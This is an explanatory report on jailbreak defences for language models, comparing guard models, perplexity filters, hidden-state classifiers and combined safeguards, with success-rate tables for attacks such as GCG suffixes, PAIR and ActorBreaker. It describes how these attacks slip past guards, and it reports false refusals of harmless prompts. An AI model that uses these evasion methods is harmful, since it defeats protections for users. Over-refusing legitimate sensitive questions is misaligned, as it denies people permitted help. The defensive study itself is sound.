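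OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red is a much larger effort of the same kind. Models have also become better at resisting familiar framings. Luo and Han (2026) compared 19 attacks and 15 defences in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. With five attempts per request, a DAN template worked on 95% of requests with Vicuna, none with GPT-4o and 1% with Claude Sonnet 4. Simply repeating the harmful request worked more often on the two newer models, at 7% and 5% respectively. Luo and Han think that modern safety training covers fixed personas. An evolved prompt that still resembles DAN could fail for the same reason.

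### Checking the prompt or the answer

A guard model is a classifier that screens a language model's input or output. An input guard has to recognise a harmful request however it is worded. The attacker writes all the text the guard reads and can disguise the request in any way the target model can still follow.

An output guard checks text that the attacker controls only indirectly and that must contain the forbidden information to be useful to them. If pancake recipes were forbidden, for example, someone might ask for one by describing a childhood breakfast without naming the dish. An input guard could easily miss that request, but the answer would still list flour, eggs and milk.

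A guard can check an answer only after the system has generated some text, so the user either waits or reads part of the answer before the check is finished. A short answer may mean little without the question, so some guards read the whole exchange. An attacker can also resend the same prompt and get a different answer. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, found that testing only one answer per prompt underestimates how often small models produce harmful text.

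Xu and colleagues tested five defences, including Llama Guard as an input guard. Of the other four, SelfReminder adds safety instructions to the system prompt, Hidden State Guard classifies a model's internal response to the prompt, Aligner rewrites the answer, and CircuitBreaker retrains the model. The table shows how much each defence reduced an attack's success rate on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, in that order:

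| Attack | SelfReminder | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard | Aligner | CircuitBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 16%, 96% | 99%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 98%, 99% | 90%, 90% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 53%, 99% | 31%, 0% | 99%, 100% | 25%, 61% | 83%, 90% |
| PAIR | 15%, 78% | 25%, 0% | 96%, 97% | 12%, 15% | 47%, 76% |
| ActorBreaker | 15%, 62% | 21%, 52% | 32%, 46% | 65%, 2% | 63%, 24% |

LLM-Adaptive combines a prompt template with an optimised suffix, and Llama Guard blocks nearly all of its attacks. On Llama-3, Llama Guard has no effect on AutoDAN-Turbo or PAIR, whose attacker models can reword the request until it looks harmless. ActorBreaker, which spreads the request over a conversation, gets past every defence fairly often.

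Hidden State Guard reduced the success rate of 11 of the 13 attacks studied by at least 96%. A harmful request may produce a similar internal state however it is worded, once the model has processed its meaning. Xu and colleagues caution that such defences still need testing against attackers who design prompts with the model's internal state in mind.

Hidden State Guard and Llama Guard reportedly caused almost no loss in performance on normal tasks. But the tasks were mostly mathematics and logic, which hardly resemble harmful requests, so the test doesn't measure how often a guard would block a harmless question about medicines or computer security. Hidden State Guard added 3.2 seconds of delay, Llama Guard 0.8 and Aligner almost 30.

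### An output guard against readable suffixes

Li and Liu tested a newer version, Llama Guard 3, on the model's answers. They compared random suffixes, GCG suffixes and their own, most of which had perplexities typical of ordinary text. The table gives average success rates over 13 open models. A request counts as broken if any of eight suffixes worked:

| Suffixes | No defence | Perplexity filter | Output guard | Both |
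|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% | at most 6.1% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% | at most 1.0% |
| Li and Liu's | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% | 16.6% to 17.5% |

The perplexity filter stopped GCG and barely affected the readable suffixes. The output guard greatly reduced the success of all three kinds of suffix. It blocked a similar share of answers for each kind, 52% to 56%, as one would expect from a classifier that judges the answer's content. Li and Liu's suffixes kept their lead because they tended to fail on different requests, which makes eight attempts more useful.

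The guard was much less effective on Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models that best resisted the suffixes, than it was on average. It reduced the success rate of Li and Liu's suffixes on this model only from 37.9% to 30.4%. The guard and the study's judge may have classified different answers from this model as harmful.

These attacks were also not designed to get past the guard, so an attacker who knows about it might exceed their 17.5% success rate.

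### Combining defences

Luo and Han tested defences separately and in combination against five attacks. A perplexity filter alone reduced attack success by 19.2% on average, and methods that modify the prompt, each used alone, reduced it by 2% to 18%. Guard models did much better. WildGuard, an open guard model, reduced success by 79.9% when it checked prompts and by 70.8% when it checked answers. Checking the answer is therefore not always better than checking the prompt, and how well a guard recognises disguised requests may matter more.

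The table compares three combinations the researchers recommend. They first measured the reduction in attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then repeated the test on two newer models. The false refusals come from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones:

| | Input guards | Input and output guards | Both, plus a modified prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in attacks, older models | 86.7% | 94.6% | 97.4% |
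| Reduction, GPT-5.4 mini | 90.4% | 92.3% | 100.0% |
| Reduction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.8% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| Change in answer quality, GPT-5.4 mini | −6.3% | −1.9% | +1.4% |
| Change in answer quality, Gemini | −10.1% | −2.5% | −0.5% |
| False refusals, GPT-5.4 mini | 1.2% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| False refusals, Gemini | 1.2% | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Added delay | none | 0.48 s | 2.16 s |
| Size of added models (parameters) | 7.1 billion | 35.1 billion | 43.1 billion |

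Adding output guards helps less than it would if the two stages made independent mistakes. In the second combination, the input guards alone reduced attack success by 82.3%, and the output guards alone by 83.7%. If their mistakes were independent, the two stages together would let through about 2.9% of the attacks that succeeded without guards. The actual figure was 5.4%, probably because both stages miss some of the same attacks.

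The combinations also rank differently on the two measures of harm to ordinary users. The first combination refuses only three of the 250 XSTest prompts but lowers answer quality most on AlpacaEval's everyday instructions. The larger combinations refuse about 20 XSTest prompts but hardly affect answer quality on AlpacaEval. The first combination uses different input guards from the other two, which may explain the difference. A company running a medical or security service would probably care more about XSTest, since its users often ask legitimate questions on sensitive subjects.

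Luo and Han chose the five attacks for their success on undefended models, so none was designed to defeat these combinations. Each attack was a single message, and neither of the 2023 AutoDAN methods was included. Luo and Han left out the strongest commercial models because the attacks almost never worked on them in pilot tests, so there would have been too little to measure.

### Safeguards in use in 2026

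The leading developers now combine several of these defences. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system for Anthropic's Claude models that checks exchanges in two stages. A lightweight probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system needs about one forty-third of the computation of an earlier design that ran a full classifier on every exchange, and testers found high-risk vulnerabilities at a 43% lower rate.

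The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.038% for the earlier design. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the share of all queries it wrongly refused should be lower. This rate is far below the false refusal rates on XSTest, but most production queries are unlike that test's borderline prompts.

Anthropic also runs cybersecurity classifiers separately from its Fable models. According to SecurityWeek, the company argues that a prompt that overcomes the model's refusals does not automatically disable the classifiers. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model has stronger cyber abilities, and it accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless uses. It reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that the classifiers block requests more often than with Opus 5.

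Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and it has published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Franco's confirmed jailbreaks of the same model do not contradict this statement, since they may be less serious, and Franco's test left out the filters and monitoring of a commercial service.

OpenAI uses model refusals, classifiers around the model and later detection of misuse. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity to detect cyber abuse, an approach similar to Hidden State Guard. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This appears to measure the model's own refusals, so it gives little indication of how often a request would get past all of these defences.

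OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks, including in longer interactions, and says the model applies stricter limits to users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI retested jailbreaks found in earlier testing and ran new attacks with its latest automated red-teaming models. The overview gives no success rates for either, so readers can't compare Astra's resistance to known jailbreaks with its resistance to new ones.
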